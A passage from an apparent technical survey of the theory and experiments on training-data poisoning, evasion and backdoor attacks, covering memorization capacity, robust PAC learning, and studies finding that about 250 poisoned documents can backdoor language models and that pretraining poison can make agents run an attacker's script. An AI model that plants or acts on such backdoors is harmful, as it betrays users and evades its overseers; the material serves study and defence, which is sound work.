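Here Φ⁻¹(5 × 10⁻⁷) is −4.89 and Φ(2.33) is 0.99, so a shift of 4.89 + 2.33 = 7.22 reaches the error region from at least 99% of inputs. This is about 7% of an input's typical length. The theorem scales inputs to have length about n, which makes the shift 722 and the typical length 10,000. The general formula with k₁ = k₂ = ½ gives a shift of 8.05 in ordinary units, which is only slightly larger than 7.22.

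The dimension affects this result only through the length of the inputs. In a million dimensions the shift would still be 7.2, but the typical input length would be 1,000. Reducing γ also offers little protection, since even γ = 10⁻¹² raises the required shift to only about 9.5.

These figures cover error regions of any shape, but a smaller shift is enough if h is itself a half-space through the origin. Its error region is a thin wedge along the boundary of the true concept, so the attacker only has to move an input to that boundary. For 99% of inputs, this distance is less than 2.6, no matter how thin the wedge is.

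### What the deletions add

Much of the same argument applies to evasion attacks without poisoning. If c₁ and c₂ are chosen to disagree on at most 1/(100m) of inputs, then with 99% probability none of the m training examples falls in Δ, and the learner again cannot tell the concepts apart. The resulting error region has probability of order 1/m, and an attacker can reach it with a budget of order √(n log m).

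A learner can therefore resist a given budget only if m is so large that the attacker cannot reach the error region within that budget. Diochnos and colleagues show that for a budget of ρn, with ρ shrinking as n grows, the learner needs at least 2^Ω(ρ²n) examples, where Ω hides a constant factor. For example, if the budget is n^0.9, the exponent is of order n^0.8. A learner that has to resist every budget smaller than order n needs exponentially many examples in n, and one that has to resist budgets of √n times a power of log n needs more than polynomially many.

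In the Gaussian example, training on 10,000 untampered examples leaves an error region of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the evasion attacker succeeds with a shift of 7.2 without any deletion. With 10 billion examples, the guaranteed error region is a million times smaller and the required shift rises to about 9.5, so an attacker limited to 7.2 may fail. But if A₁ can delete one example in a million, it removes about 10,000 of the 10 billion, the error region stays at 5 × 10⁻⁷, and a shift of 7.2 is still enough. The same would be true with any number of examples.

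The wedge may also explain why Diochnos and colleagues say that evasion alone can make half-spaces unlearnable if the concepts may use real numbers with unlimited precision. A learner that outputs a half-space would never get the angle exactly right, and 99% of inputs are within 2.6 of any wedge, however thin. A real computer can represent only finitely many half-spaces, so with enough data (perhaps exponentially much) a learner can find the right one and have no error region. Deletion prevents the learner from doing so in this case too.

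### Limits of the attack

The theorem allows A₁ to delete a fraction η of the training set, but the proof bounds only the expected number of deletions. If γ = η, the number of examples in Δ will exceed the limit about half the time in a large sample. Choosing a slightly smaller Δ fixes this. Suppose the attacker may delete 1,000 of a billion examples. With γ = 0.9 × 10⁻⁶, the expected number of deletions is 900, with a standard deviation of 30, and the attacker exceeds the limit less than once in a thousand attempts. The shift needed at test time rises by only about 0.02.

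The attack also requires A₁ to know where two plausible concepts differ and to recognise every example there, and A₂ to know where h is wrong. The theorem puts no limit on how much computation this takes. Anyone who can find the region where h is wrong can use it, whereas a backdoor responds to a trigger that its owner chose and can keep secret.

The altered inputs may also be less alarming than a 99% risk suggests. In the half-space example, the attacker moves a message to the boundary between spam and legitimate mail, where the filter misclassifies some very close cases. A shift of 7.2 is more than enough to turn nearly any spam message into legitimate mail, whereas a backdoor trigger leaves the message as spam.

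Real data may not be concentrated. Even a Gaussian distribution becomes less concentrated when it is stretched. Prescott and colleagues show that, for Euclidean distance, the guaranteed expansion depends on the largest standard deviation in any direction. If one direction in the example had a standard deviation of 10, the typical length would still be about 100, but the shift needed to guarantee 99% would be 72.

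Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to measure concentration from samples by searching for a region that has at least a given probability but as few inputs as possible nearby. Such a region limits how much of real classifiers' vulnerability concentration can explain. On most of the image benchmarks they tested, the best classifiers of the time were much more vulnerable than concentration required.

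Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces and found regions that were even harder to reach. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range. They estimated that an imperfect classifier could in principle withstand such changes on more than 93% of images, compared with about 82% in the earlier work, but they did not build one. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) refines the CIFAR-10 estimate by accounting for how unsure people are about each image's label.

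These measurements weaken the last step of the theorem for images, though not the deletion step. The attacker could still leave the learner with a small error region, but might be able to reach it from only a small share of images. However, the measurements come from a search for the error region that is hardest to reach, and the attacker, who chooses Δ, could pick an easier one.

### The opposite result for corrupted-input risk

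Learning theory is much more encouraging when the prediction has to match the original label and the training data are clean. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that, for any known choice of sets U(x), every class with finite VC dimension is PAC learnable even when an attacker can replace each test input x with any member of U(x), such as any input within a distance b of x.

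The learner may have to be improper, meaning that it outputs a hypothesis from outside the class. The natural proper method is robust ERM, which chooses the hypothesis with the fewest training examples on which the attacker could cause an error. Montasser and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 on which robust ERM and every other proper method fail. Its hypotheses label nearly everything +1, but each has weak points near some of the inputs that it labels −1. Robust ERM avoids hypotheses with weak points near the training inputs, but the one it picks may have many near other inputs. Because no two hypotheses share a weak point, a majority vote of three would have none, but the vote is not in the class.

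The 2019 learner could need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension d. Two papers in 2026 removed this exponential dependence. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, runs robust ERM on many random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote, which reduces the number of examples needed to linear in d. The number of runs can still be exponential in d, and Montasser proves that for some classes no learner that relies on robust ERM can avoid this, even with unlimited data.

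Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reach

m = O((d + log(1/δ))/ε)

in the realizable case, with ε² in place of ε in the agnostic case. These are the best possible rates for ordinary PAC learning, so under corrupted-input risk, robustness costs no extra data in the worst case, up to constants. Their learner trains a model on every subset of the training set and takes a vote.

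To bound the learner's risk in the realizable case, the proof leaves out one example at a time and checks whether an attacker could make the vote of the remaining models wrong on it. This happens for at most 60d examples, however large the training set. A model trained on an example is right everywhere in that example's set U(x), so a model that errs on r examples must have been trained on a subset that omits all r, and only one subset in 2^r does. If many examples were vulnerable, a large share of the models would each make many errors. But the VC dimension limits how many patterns of errors are possible, so more models would share a pattern than the one-in-2^r limit allows.

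These theorems do not contradict the result of Diochnos and colleagues, as the example of Gaussian half-spaces shows. Suppose the attacker can shift inputs by up to 7.2. The realizable case requires a hypothesis that is correct on every input and every point within 7.2 of it, so the two classes must be more than 7.2 apart. But by concentration of measure, nearly all Gaussian inputs lie within 7.2 of the larger class, so the smaller class would contain less than one in a trillion inputs. Half-spaces through the origin split the inputs evenly, so the realizable theorem does not apply to them.

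The agnostic theorem applies but guarantees little, because even the best hypothesis is poor. Any hypothesis gives at least half the inputs the same label, say "spam". Nearly every legitimate message is within 7.2 of that half, so the attacker can get nearly all legitimate mail labelled as spam. Every hypothesis therefore has a corrupted-input risk of about 50% or more. A learner can come within ε of the best hypothesis by labelling every message as spam, without looking at any data.

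When the classes are far enough apart, the deletion attack does little damage under corrupted-input risk. The remaining examples are still independent draws from outside Δ, so the robust learner's guarantee holds there, and inputs inside Δ add at most γ to the risk. This argument covers only an attacker who deletes a fixed region, because Montasser and colleagues assume clean training data and say that resisting a corrupted training set is a separate problem.

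### How small can the test-time change be?

Diochnos and colleagues left open how large the test-time budget must be before the number of examples required grows faster than any polynomial. Their proof needs a budget slightly larger than √n, but Gourdeau and colleagues showed that a much smaller one is enough for monotone conjunctions on n random bits. In that case, a polynomial number of examples is enough if the attacker can flip up to a constant times log n bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than log n.

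*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) gives a stronger lower bound. A learner facing ρ flips needs at least 2^(κρ) examples for any κ below 2, provided n is large enough. For ten flips, this approaches 2²⁰, or about a million. The bound also holds for every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including decision lists and half-spaces on bits.

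Both lower bounds use two conjunctions with no bits in common, each about 2ρ bits long. A random input satisfies either one so rarely that every training example is likely to be negative, in which case the learner can't tell which conjunction is the true one. But about half of all inputs have at least half of a given conjunction's bits on, so ρ flips are enough to satisfy it. The resulting risk is bounded below by a constant, whereas concentration of measure pushes it close to 100%. The results also cover only evasion attacks, and they apply to bit strings rather than Gaussian inputs.

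Combining deletion with this construction gives an impossibility result for a very small budget. Take two conjunctions of 21 bits each, with no bits in common. They disagree on just under one random input in a million, and A₁ deletes every example on which they do. With ten flips, A₂ can then turn about half of all inputs into ones on which the conjunctions disagree. Any hypothesis is wrong on each of these altered inputs for one of the two concepts, so for at least one concept the learner's error-region risk is about 25% or more at least half the time. This holds for any sample size and any number of bits from 42 upwards. The concentration bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues use for independent bits guarantees a risk of 99%, but it requires about 437 flips in 10,000 dimensions when the error region has probability 5 × 10⁻⁷.

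## Which learning problems leave room for a backdoor?

An attacker who can only add training examples needs the learner's hypothesis class to contain a function that labels ordinary inputs correctly and triggered inputs as the attacker wants. A flexible class may contain many such functions, while a rigid class may contain none. Manoj and Blum use a number called the memorization capacity to measure how much room a learning problem leaves for a backdoor. Under a strict definition of a successful attack, they argue that a backdoor is possible when the capacity is at least one and impossible when it is zero.

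### What the attacker has to achieve

Their model has two labels, and the true concept c belongs to the learner's class H. The attacker chooses a target label t and a label-preserving patch function, draws m inputs whose true label is not t, applies the trigger, relabels them t and adds them to the clean examples. The learner then runs ERM on everything. The attack succeeds if:

- every poisoned example has the wrong label;
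- some hypothesis in H makes no errors on the clean and poisoned examples together; and
- for any number of clean examples, with probability at least 1−δ, ERM outputs a hypothesis h with an attack success rate of at least 1−ε.

The PAC bound already guarantees low error on clean data for a hypothesis that fits enough clean examples, so low error is not a separate condition. The attack also has to work for any number of clean examples, so the owner cannot defeat it by collecting more data.

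### ERM chooses the backdoored filter

In the two-dimensional spam example, real messages have x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ = 0, and the true concept is sign(x₁). Suppose the learner uses linear classifiers through the origin. Up to scaling, every one that is right on all real mail has the form

h(x) = sign(x₁ + a·x₂).

The value of a makes no difference to real mail, so clean data cannot determine it.

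The attacker now adds spam that carries the mark (0, 1) and the label +1. A marked message sits at (x₁, 1) with x₁ < 0, and the classifier computes x₁ + a. To fit all the poisoned examples, a must be larger than M, the largest |x₁| among them. The true concept has a = 0 and misclassifies every poisoned example. Since sign(x₁ + 2x₂) makes no errors, ERM must also return a classifier with no errors, which means a > M. Any new marked spam with |x₁| below M is then classified as +1.

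With 59 poisoned emails, M has a just over 95% chance of exceeding 0.95, in which case at least 95% of marked spam reaches the inbox. This calculation does not depend on the number of clean emails.

### Memorization capacity

The attack works because marked spam never occurs in real mail and the class can label it either way while staying right on real mail. The memorization capacity counts how many such sets there are. It is the largest k for which one can find k non-empty sets X₁, …, X_k that do not overlap, such that for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k some hypothesis in H

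- gives the label b_i to every input in X_i, for each i, and
- agrees with c with probability 1 under D.

Each set must have probability zero under D, since otherwise one of its two possible labels would cause errors on real data. For a particular attacker, only reachable sets count, so each X_i must consist of the triggered versions of all non-target inputs under some permitted patch function. Memorization capacity covers only what a class can memorise in addition to solving the original problem, whereas the usual question is how much of its training data a model can memorise.

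The capacity is never larger than the VC dimension d. If we take one input from each of the k sets, the class can label these k inputs in all 2^k ways, so d is at least k.

The capacity can be as low as zero or as high as the VC dimension. It is zero for a class with a single hypothesis. To see that it can equal the VC dimension, suppose all real data sit at the origin of an n-dimensional space, and each classifier outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the coordinates is at least zero. All these classifiers agree at the origin, but they can label the n unit vectors in any way, so the capacity and the VC dimension are both n. In the spam example the VC dimension is 2 and the capacity is 1. Once the classifier is right on real mail, only a remains free, and varying a cannot produce all four labellings of any two inputs.

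If the capacity for the permitted patches is at least one, an attack exists. Some hypothesis agrees with c on D and labels every triggered input t, so it makes no errors on any mixture of clean and poisoned examples. ERM must therefore output a hypothesis that makes no errors on the training set. With enough poisoned examples, that hypothesis also labels most new triggered inputs t. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

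Conversely, suppose an attack succeeds. If triggered inputs have positive probability under D, a hypothesis that labels them t makes errors on real data at a rate that more clean data cannot reduce, which contradicts low clean error. If they have probability zero, c labels them correctly and the backdoored hypothesis labels them t. The class can therefore label them either way, so its capacity is at least one.

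This last step has a gap because it assumes that a single backdoored hypothesis is right on all of D, while the definition of success only requires that each finite training set be fitted by some backdoored hypothesis, which can differ from set to set. Suppose every filter in a class that passes marked spam also passes ordinary spam from some small region, and these regions can be arbitrarily small but are never empty. The capacity is zero, because none of these filters agrees with c on all of D. But any finite set of clean emails will miss a small enough region, so ERM still chooses a backdoored filter. The theorem holds if success requires a hypothesis that agrees with c with probability 1.

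### How much room common problems leave

For linear classifiers in n dimensions, the capacity is at least n − s if the data lie in an s-dimensional subspace. For a spam filter that weighs 10,000 words, 500 of which never occur in ordinary mail, the capacity is at least 500, and each unused word can serve as a trigger. The backdoored filter only has to give the trigger word enough weight to outweigh the most spam-like wording, which is possible because Manoj and Blum assume that inputs have a limited size.

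A spam filter that also weighs pairs of words leaves more room for a backdoor. Two common words that never appear in the same message could form a trigger, as long as a spam message is still spam after the attacker adds them.

The attacker may not need to know which directions lie outside the data's subspace. Suppose every real input is at least γ from the boundary of c, and the attacker shifts inputs by one unit in a random direction. The part of this shift within the subspace has an average squared length of s/n. If n is much larger than s/γ², that part is shorter than γ, so it cannot change a true label, and the rest of the shift lies outside the subspace.

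The 2021 proof bounds the shift along each of the s directions separately and requires n of order s·log(s/δ)/γ². Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), lowers this to (s + log(1/δ))/γ². For s = 100, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression falls from about 76,000 to about 10,300, up to constants.

Even the improved bound seems conservative. Only the part of the shift perpendicular to the boundary of c can change a label, and its typical length is 1/√n, regardless of s. In this example, about 400 dimensions would keep that length below 0.1 with 95% probability. The only other requirement is that the trigger have some part outside the subspace, which a random direction almost surely has whenever n is larger than s.

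The capacity can be zero when real data are spread over the whole domain. Manoj and Blum prove this, ignoring points exactly on the boundary of c, for linear classifiers through the origin when the domain is a convex body, such as a ball or a cube, and D gives positive probability to every small ball inside it. If x₂ in the spam example were uniform on [−1, 1], the backdoored filter sign(x₁ + 2x₂) would misclassify 37.5% of real mail, so enough clean data would rule it out.

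The proof first shows that a linear classifier with no errors on D must be right at every interior point on each side of the boundary, because correctly labelled points surround each one. Any mistakes must therefore lie on the outer surface of the body. If the classifier gave −1 to a surface point whose true label is +1, it would give −1 at both ends of a line segment from that point to an interior point on the −1 side. A linear classifier can change its answer at most once along a line, so it would give −1 along the whole segment. But the segment passes through the interior of the +1 side, where the classifier must give +1, which is a contradiction.

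A more flexible class can leave room for a backdoor even when the data cover the whole domain. Let D be uniform on the numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose c changes sign at most j times while the learner allows up to k changes. The capacity is then at least (k − j)/2, rounded down, because flipping the label of one isolated point takes two extra changes. For example, if c is a simple threshold, which changes sign once, and the learner allows up to nine changes, the capacity is at least four. The trigger replaces every non-target input with one exact number. That number has probability zero under D, so clean inputs almost surely don't activate the backdoor.

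### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

When the capacity is at least one, the number of poisoned examples that the theorem gives is

m = Ω((d + log(1/δ))/ε),

where Ω means that some constant times this expression is enough. (Manoj and Blum leave out the factor of log(1/ε) that usually multiplies d in bounds for ERM.) For the linear spam filter with d = 100, a 90% success rate with 95% confidence takes roughly 1,000 poisoned emails, up to the constant. That is about 2% of a training set of 46,000 emails, but only about 0.002% of 46 million.

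Adding clean emails does not weaken the attack, because ERM can fit the clean and poisoned examples at the same time. The true concept and the backdoored filter both fit every clean email, but only the backdoored filter also fits the poisoned examples, so it has the lower training error however many clean emails there are.

The capacity drops to zero if real messages vary slightly around the line x₂ = 0, say with x₂ uniform on [−0.01, 0.01], because any tilt of the boundary then misclassifies some real mail. But sign(x₁ + x₂) misclassifies only 0.25% of it and still passes nearly all marked spam. On 10,000 clean emails this filter makes about 25 errors, while the true concept misclassifies every poisoned one. Fifty poisoned emails are therefore enough for ERM to choose the backdoored filter over the true concept.

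With a million clean emails, the attacker would need more than 2,500 poisoned ones. So with zero capacity the poisoned fraction has to stay above about 0.25%, whereas with a capacity of one it can shrink towards zero. Zero capacity does not protect a learner that accepts a few training errors, as practical learners nearly always do.

### Which guarantee fails

The attack leaves the PAC bound on clean data intact. It corrupts the model's behaviour only outside the support of D (the region where real data can occur), which the bound never covered.

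The protection weakens gradually as inputs become rarer. If h has a risk of at most 0.1%, its error rate on a group of inputs that makes up 1% of D can be no higher than 10%. If the group makes up 0.1% of D or less, h could be wrong on all of it, so the bound gives no protection. This includes marked spam, which makes up 0% of D.

The attack does defeat the common expectation that, in realizable learning, the true concept will be among the hypotheses with the fewest training errors. This failure is specific to ERM, and a learner that had some other reason to choose c would be safe. In the hybrid attack of Diochnos and colleagues, by contrast, no learner can tell which of two concepts is true.

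### A limit on the weights can expose the poison

Manoj and Blum give an example of a learner that uses extra knowledge about the data. Suppose some linear boundary through the origin is at least γ from every real input, γ is the largest such margin, and the trigger moves an input by at most γ. The learner looks for a weight vector w of length at most 1/γ such that

y·⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example (x, y),

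where y is the label and ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Clean data always allow such a vector. With enough clean and poisoned examples there is none, so the failed search reveals that someone has tampered with the data.

To see why, suppose some w did fit everything. It would also fit most new inputs, so there would be a spam message x with ⟨w, x⟩ ≤ −1 whose marked version had a sum of at least 1. The trigger would therefore raise the sum by at least 2. A shift of length γ can do that only if w has length at least 2/γ, which is twice the limit.

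If no real message in the spam example has x₁ between −0.2 and 0.2, then γ = 0.2 and the limit on the length of w is 5. Fitting the clean data already requires a weight of 5 on x₁. With a mark of length 0.2, also fitting the marked spam requires a weight of about 30 on x₂, which puts w far over the limit. A much longer mark is harder to detect this way. With a mark of length 100, a weight of 0.06 is enough, which makes w only 0.007% longer than the limit. A learner with a rough estimate of γ would miss this excess, which helps explain why the theorem covers only short triggers.

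The test shows that the training set contains poison but not which examples are poisoned. (Manoj and Blum also prove results on detecting and filtering poison under further assumptions.)

Experiments in *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) are consistent with this account. A model could learn a backdoor only by making its decision function significantly more complex, and strong enough regularisation (a penalty or limit on complexity) prevented this. Some settings produced models that were accurate on clean data and resisted the attack. The size of the trigger also mattered, as the calculation with short and long marks would suggest.

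### What training prefers

The existence theorems treat all hypotheses with zero training error alike. For linear classifiers, any shift out of the subspace containing the data can serve as a backdoor trigger, however small, because the classifier can give that direction as much weight as necessary. Real training methods favour some hypotheses over others, and many stop before they fit every example.

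In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analysed linear models with a penalty on large weights, trained on two Gaussian classes with the number of dimensions proportional to the number of examples. For squared loss, they prove that the most effective direction for a trigger of a given length is the one in which clean data vary least. Data in a subspace are the extreme case, because they have no variance outside it. They saw the same pattern in logistic regression and ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. They also found that strengthening the trigger in the training data eventually weakens the attack, which the existence theorems cannot account for.

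Gaussian data that vary in every direction fill the whole space, so linear classifiers through the origin have zero memorization capacity. The two classes also overlap, so no classifier is always right. Manoj and Blum's theorems therefore do not apply here, but backdoors still work.

Memorization capacity is harder to compute for a neural network, because one would have to know exactly where real data can occur and which functions the network can represent while remaining correct on that data. The bound on the amount of poison is also very loose for large models. With a VC dimension of one million, it gives at least 10 million poisoned examples for a 90% success rate, ignoring a constant factor, while Chen and colleagues needed 57 images for about that rate. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that arguments from VC dimension do not explain how neural networks generalise.

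Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, propose a looser condition meant for learning models in general. They hypothesize that in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data has little effect on the model's predictions for the original data, provided the two sets are far apart. They based this on a theoretical study of kernel models, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples, and their experiments with deep networks on standard image datasets supported it.

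A simple kernel model shows why distance can help the attacker. Suppose the model averages the labels of the training examples, weighting an example at distance r by exp(−r²/(2w²)), with w = 0.2. When the model classifies an ordinary message, a marked training message at distance 1 gets about four millionths of the weight of an identical training message. Poisoned examples can therefore determine the label of marked spam with almost no effect on ordinary mail.

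The hypothesis allows small changes on clean data, while memorization capacity allows none, so the hypothesis suits learners that never fit their training data exactly. But distance from the real data is not enough to make a backdoor possible in every model. In the two-dimensional example, a poisoned message at (−5, 0) with the label +1 is far from all real mail, yet no linear classifier through the origin can fit both it and the real messages. A mark at (0, 1) is much closer, but it works because real mail has no component in that direction.

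## How many poisoned examples does a backdoor need, and how strong a trigger?

About 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model, and the number hardly changes as the model and its training set grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found this by training 72 models from scratch. Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model is a very large amount of text.

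### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and repeated every combination three times.

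Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The experimenters had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 for every model size.

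The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the usual training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the set for the largest. If a backdoor needed a fixed fraction of the data, the largest model would have required more than 5,000 documents.

The larger models see more clean data, though, and also learn more from each example, so these effects could cancel out. Some other experiments kept the model fixed and changed only the data. In one, Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at three stages of its training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack worked well after four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples each, whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. In another, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for the same language switch on datasets of 1,000, 10,000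 and 100,000 examples. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in all three.

They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, with n for the size of the dataset and m for the number of poisoned examples:

Attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^m).

Under this formula, a hundredfold larger dataset requires only about five more poisoned examples at any target success rate. For Pythia, the best fit did not include n. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they tested.

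The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. Lowering GPT-3.5's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch also made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and each batch provides only one update, however many poisoned examples it contains.

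Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and these models were tested before they were trained as assistants. Training Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, a simple imitation of assistant training, brought the German backdoor's success rate close to zero.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more difficult behaviour, making an agent download and run the attacker's script. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor had to survive this second stage. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned and a file path containing a company's name as the trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger,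 it did so on 10.5%.

When only 0.0005% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model still responded to the trigger occasionally. That is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents contain. But the 10.5% success rate with a rare string took 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times as many as in those documents. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour measured during pretraining, and an attacker who wants something more elaborate may need much more poisoned data.

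### Bounds based on the poisoned fraction

Manoj and Blum's bound also does not depend on the amount of clean data, but it is far too high for large neural networks and does not account for the trigger's strength.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) relates an attack's outcome to the fraction of data poisoned, the trigger and the distribution of clean data. In its model, the attacker shifts a random fraction η of the training inputs by a fixed vector, the trigger, and gives them all the target label. After training, the same shift activates the backdoor. The learner predicts the probability of each label, and risk here means the average gap between its predictions and the best possible ones.

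If the gap is measured by absolute difference, their upper bounds simplify to

Risk on clean inputs ≤ (R + T)/(1 − η)

Risk on triggered inputs ≤ (R + T)/η.

R is the learner's risk on the whole poisoned mixture. T measures how far the clean data spread in the trigger's direction. It is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average in that direction, taken for the class where this probability is higher. The bounds also require the trigger to be at least four times as long as the distance between the two class averages in its direction.

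The bound divides by η because triggered inputs make up only a fraction η of the mixture, so in the worst case all of a small average error falls on them. If R + T is 0.001 and the attacker poisons 10% of the data, the risk on triggered inputs is at most 0.01. If the attacker poisons only 0.1%, the bound rises to 1, which is no guarantee. For the poisoned fraction in the 13-billion-parameter model, the bound is informative only if R + T is below about one in 600,000.

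A longer trigger reduces T by moving the poisoned examples away from the clean ones. If the two groups stay close together, the learner gets similar inputs with conflicting labels, and Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on its risk that holds however much training data it has.

For Gaussian data and a fixed poisoned fraction, a successful trigger must have a length of order √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. The required length grows with n because an attack counts as successful only if the poisoned model's risk is within a constant factor of a clean model's. A clean model's risk falls as n grows, so the overlap between clean and triggered data must shrink too. Because Gaussian tails fall off so quickly, going from 10,000 training examples to 100 million makes the necessary trigger only about 41% longer.

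The best direction for the trigger is the one in which clean data vary least. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger along it works however short it is, as with linear classifiers that have unused dimensions. Wang and colleagues tested trigger directions on two-dimensional Gaussian data and found that triggers at right angles to the difference between the classes worked best. That was also the direction of least variance, so the experiment does not show which property made them work best.

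In an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, the trigger was a square patch in the corner. Doubling the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, raised accuracy on the attacker's task from 87% to 99%.

These results assume that the poisoned fraction stays above some fixed level. Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack can succeed as the fraction shrinks towards zero, which is the situation in the language-model experiments. They conjectured that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

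Clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has its correct label, face a similar difficulty. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 generalisation bound by Yu, Liu and colleagues that covers neural networks. The bound limits the risk on triggered inputs to roughly L/η, where L is the average loss on the poisoned training set. With one poisoned example among n, η is 1/n, so the limit is roughly the total loss over the whole training set. That total can be too large for the bound to be useful even when the average loss is very low.

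### When one example is enough

Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor if it is large. Their attacker does not see the training data but knows the number of clean examples n, a limit R on the length of each input, the learning algorithm and its settings, and a limit B on the size of the model's outputs.

The simplest case is a linear classifier that computes a score f·x and chooses the label by its sign. Training minimises

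½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y·(f·x)),

where the sum covers all training examples and C sets how much errors matter compared with large weights. An example stops contributing to the loss once its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example of length r in that direction, labelled +1. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so with high probability the cosine of its angle with every clean example is below some small number τ. The theorem requires

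r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

This follows because, at the minimum, f is C times the sum of y·x over the examples that contribute to the loss. (Examples exactly at the margin may count for less.) If the poisoned example had a score below 1, it would contribute to the loss and so add Cr² to its own score, while the clean examples together could subtract at most CnτRr. For any r above the threshold, the difference is greater than 1, so the score would be above 1, which is a contradiction. The poisoned example must therefore have a score of at least 1.

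To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B times the poisoned example to a new input. The ordinary part of the score is at least −B and the trigger adds at least B, so the total is at least 0 and the classifier outputs +1.

An attacker who uses only one poisoned example has to make it stronger, which here means much longer than the clean ones. With 10,000 clean examples in 10,000 dimensions and R = C = 1, τ = 0.05 holds for all the clean examples with more than 99% probability, and the poisoned example has to be about 500 times as long as the longest permitted clean one. With a million clean examples, τ has to rise to about 0.06 and the length of the poisoned example to about 60,000.

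The calculation assumes that every clean example counteracts the attack as strongly as possible, which rarely happens. In experiments on seven datasets, one poisoned example was enough to backdoor both linear models and neural networks. For the spam data and CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest ordinary input. The trigger could still be conspicuous, and for CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long as the longest ordinary image.

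An attacker who knows a direction that clean data never use has a much easier task. The clean examples have no effect along that direction, so τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, however many clean examples there are. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned linear model then gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as a clean model.

Their theorem for neural networks needs more assumptions. The network must have ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and no bias terms (constants added at each layer). The layers must be very wide, the initial weights must be random, and the weights must change only a limited amount during training. The attacker must also know how quickly the network's output can change near the poisoned example. Without bias terms, doubling an input doubles the output, so the attacker can add to an input a multiple of the poisoned example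 large enough that the ordinary part of the input hardly matters.

Peinemann and colleagues do not consider whether a defender would notice the poisoned example. One 500 times as long as any other would be easy to find, so the theorem shows more about what training allows than about what an attacker could get past an inspection.

### When a stronger training trigger backfires

Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and testing. An attacker may have to use a small trigger in the real world, such as a small sticker, but be able to put a stronger one in the training data. Flynn and colleagues study this case for linear models trained on two Gaussian classes. They keep the test trigger fixed and vary the strength α of the training trigger.

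A model's response to the trigger depends on the weight it gives to the trigger's direction. For squared loss and a trigger nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, this weight is approximately

Aα/(B + Kα²),

where A, B and K do not depend on α (and B is no longer the output limit of the one-poison theorem). The expression rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. The peak is at

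α*² = (1 + τg_μ) / (τηg_v · (1 + τ(1 − η)g_μ)).

Here g_μ = μᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹μ and g_v = vᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹v, where μ is the class average, v is the trigger's direction, Σ is the covariance of the data, and λ is the penalty on large weights. The number τ now lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data, the penalty and the ratio of dimensions to examples.

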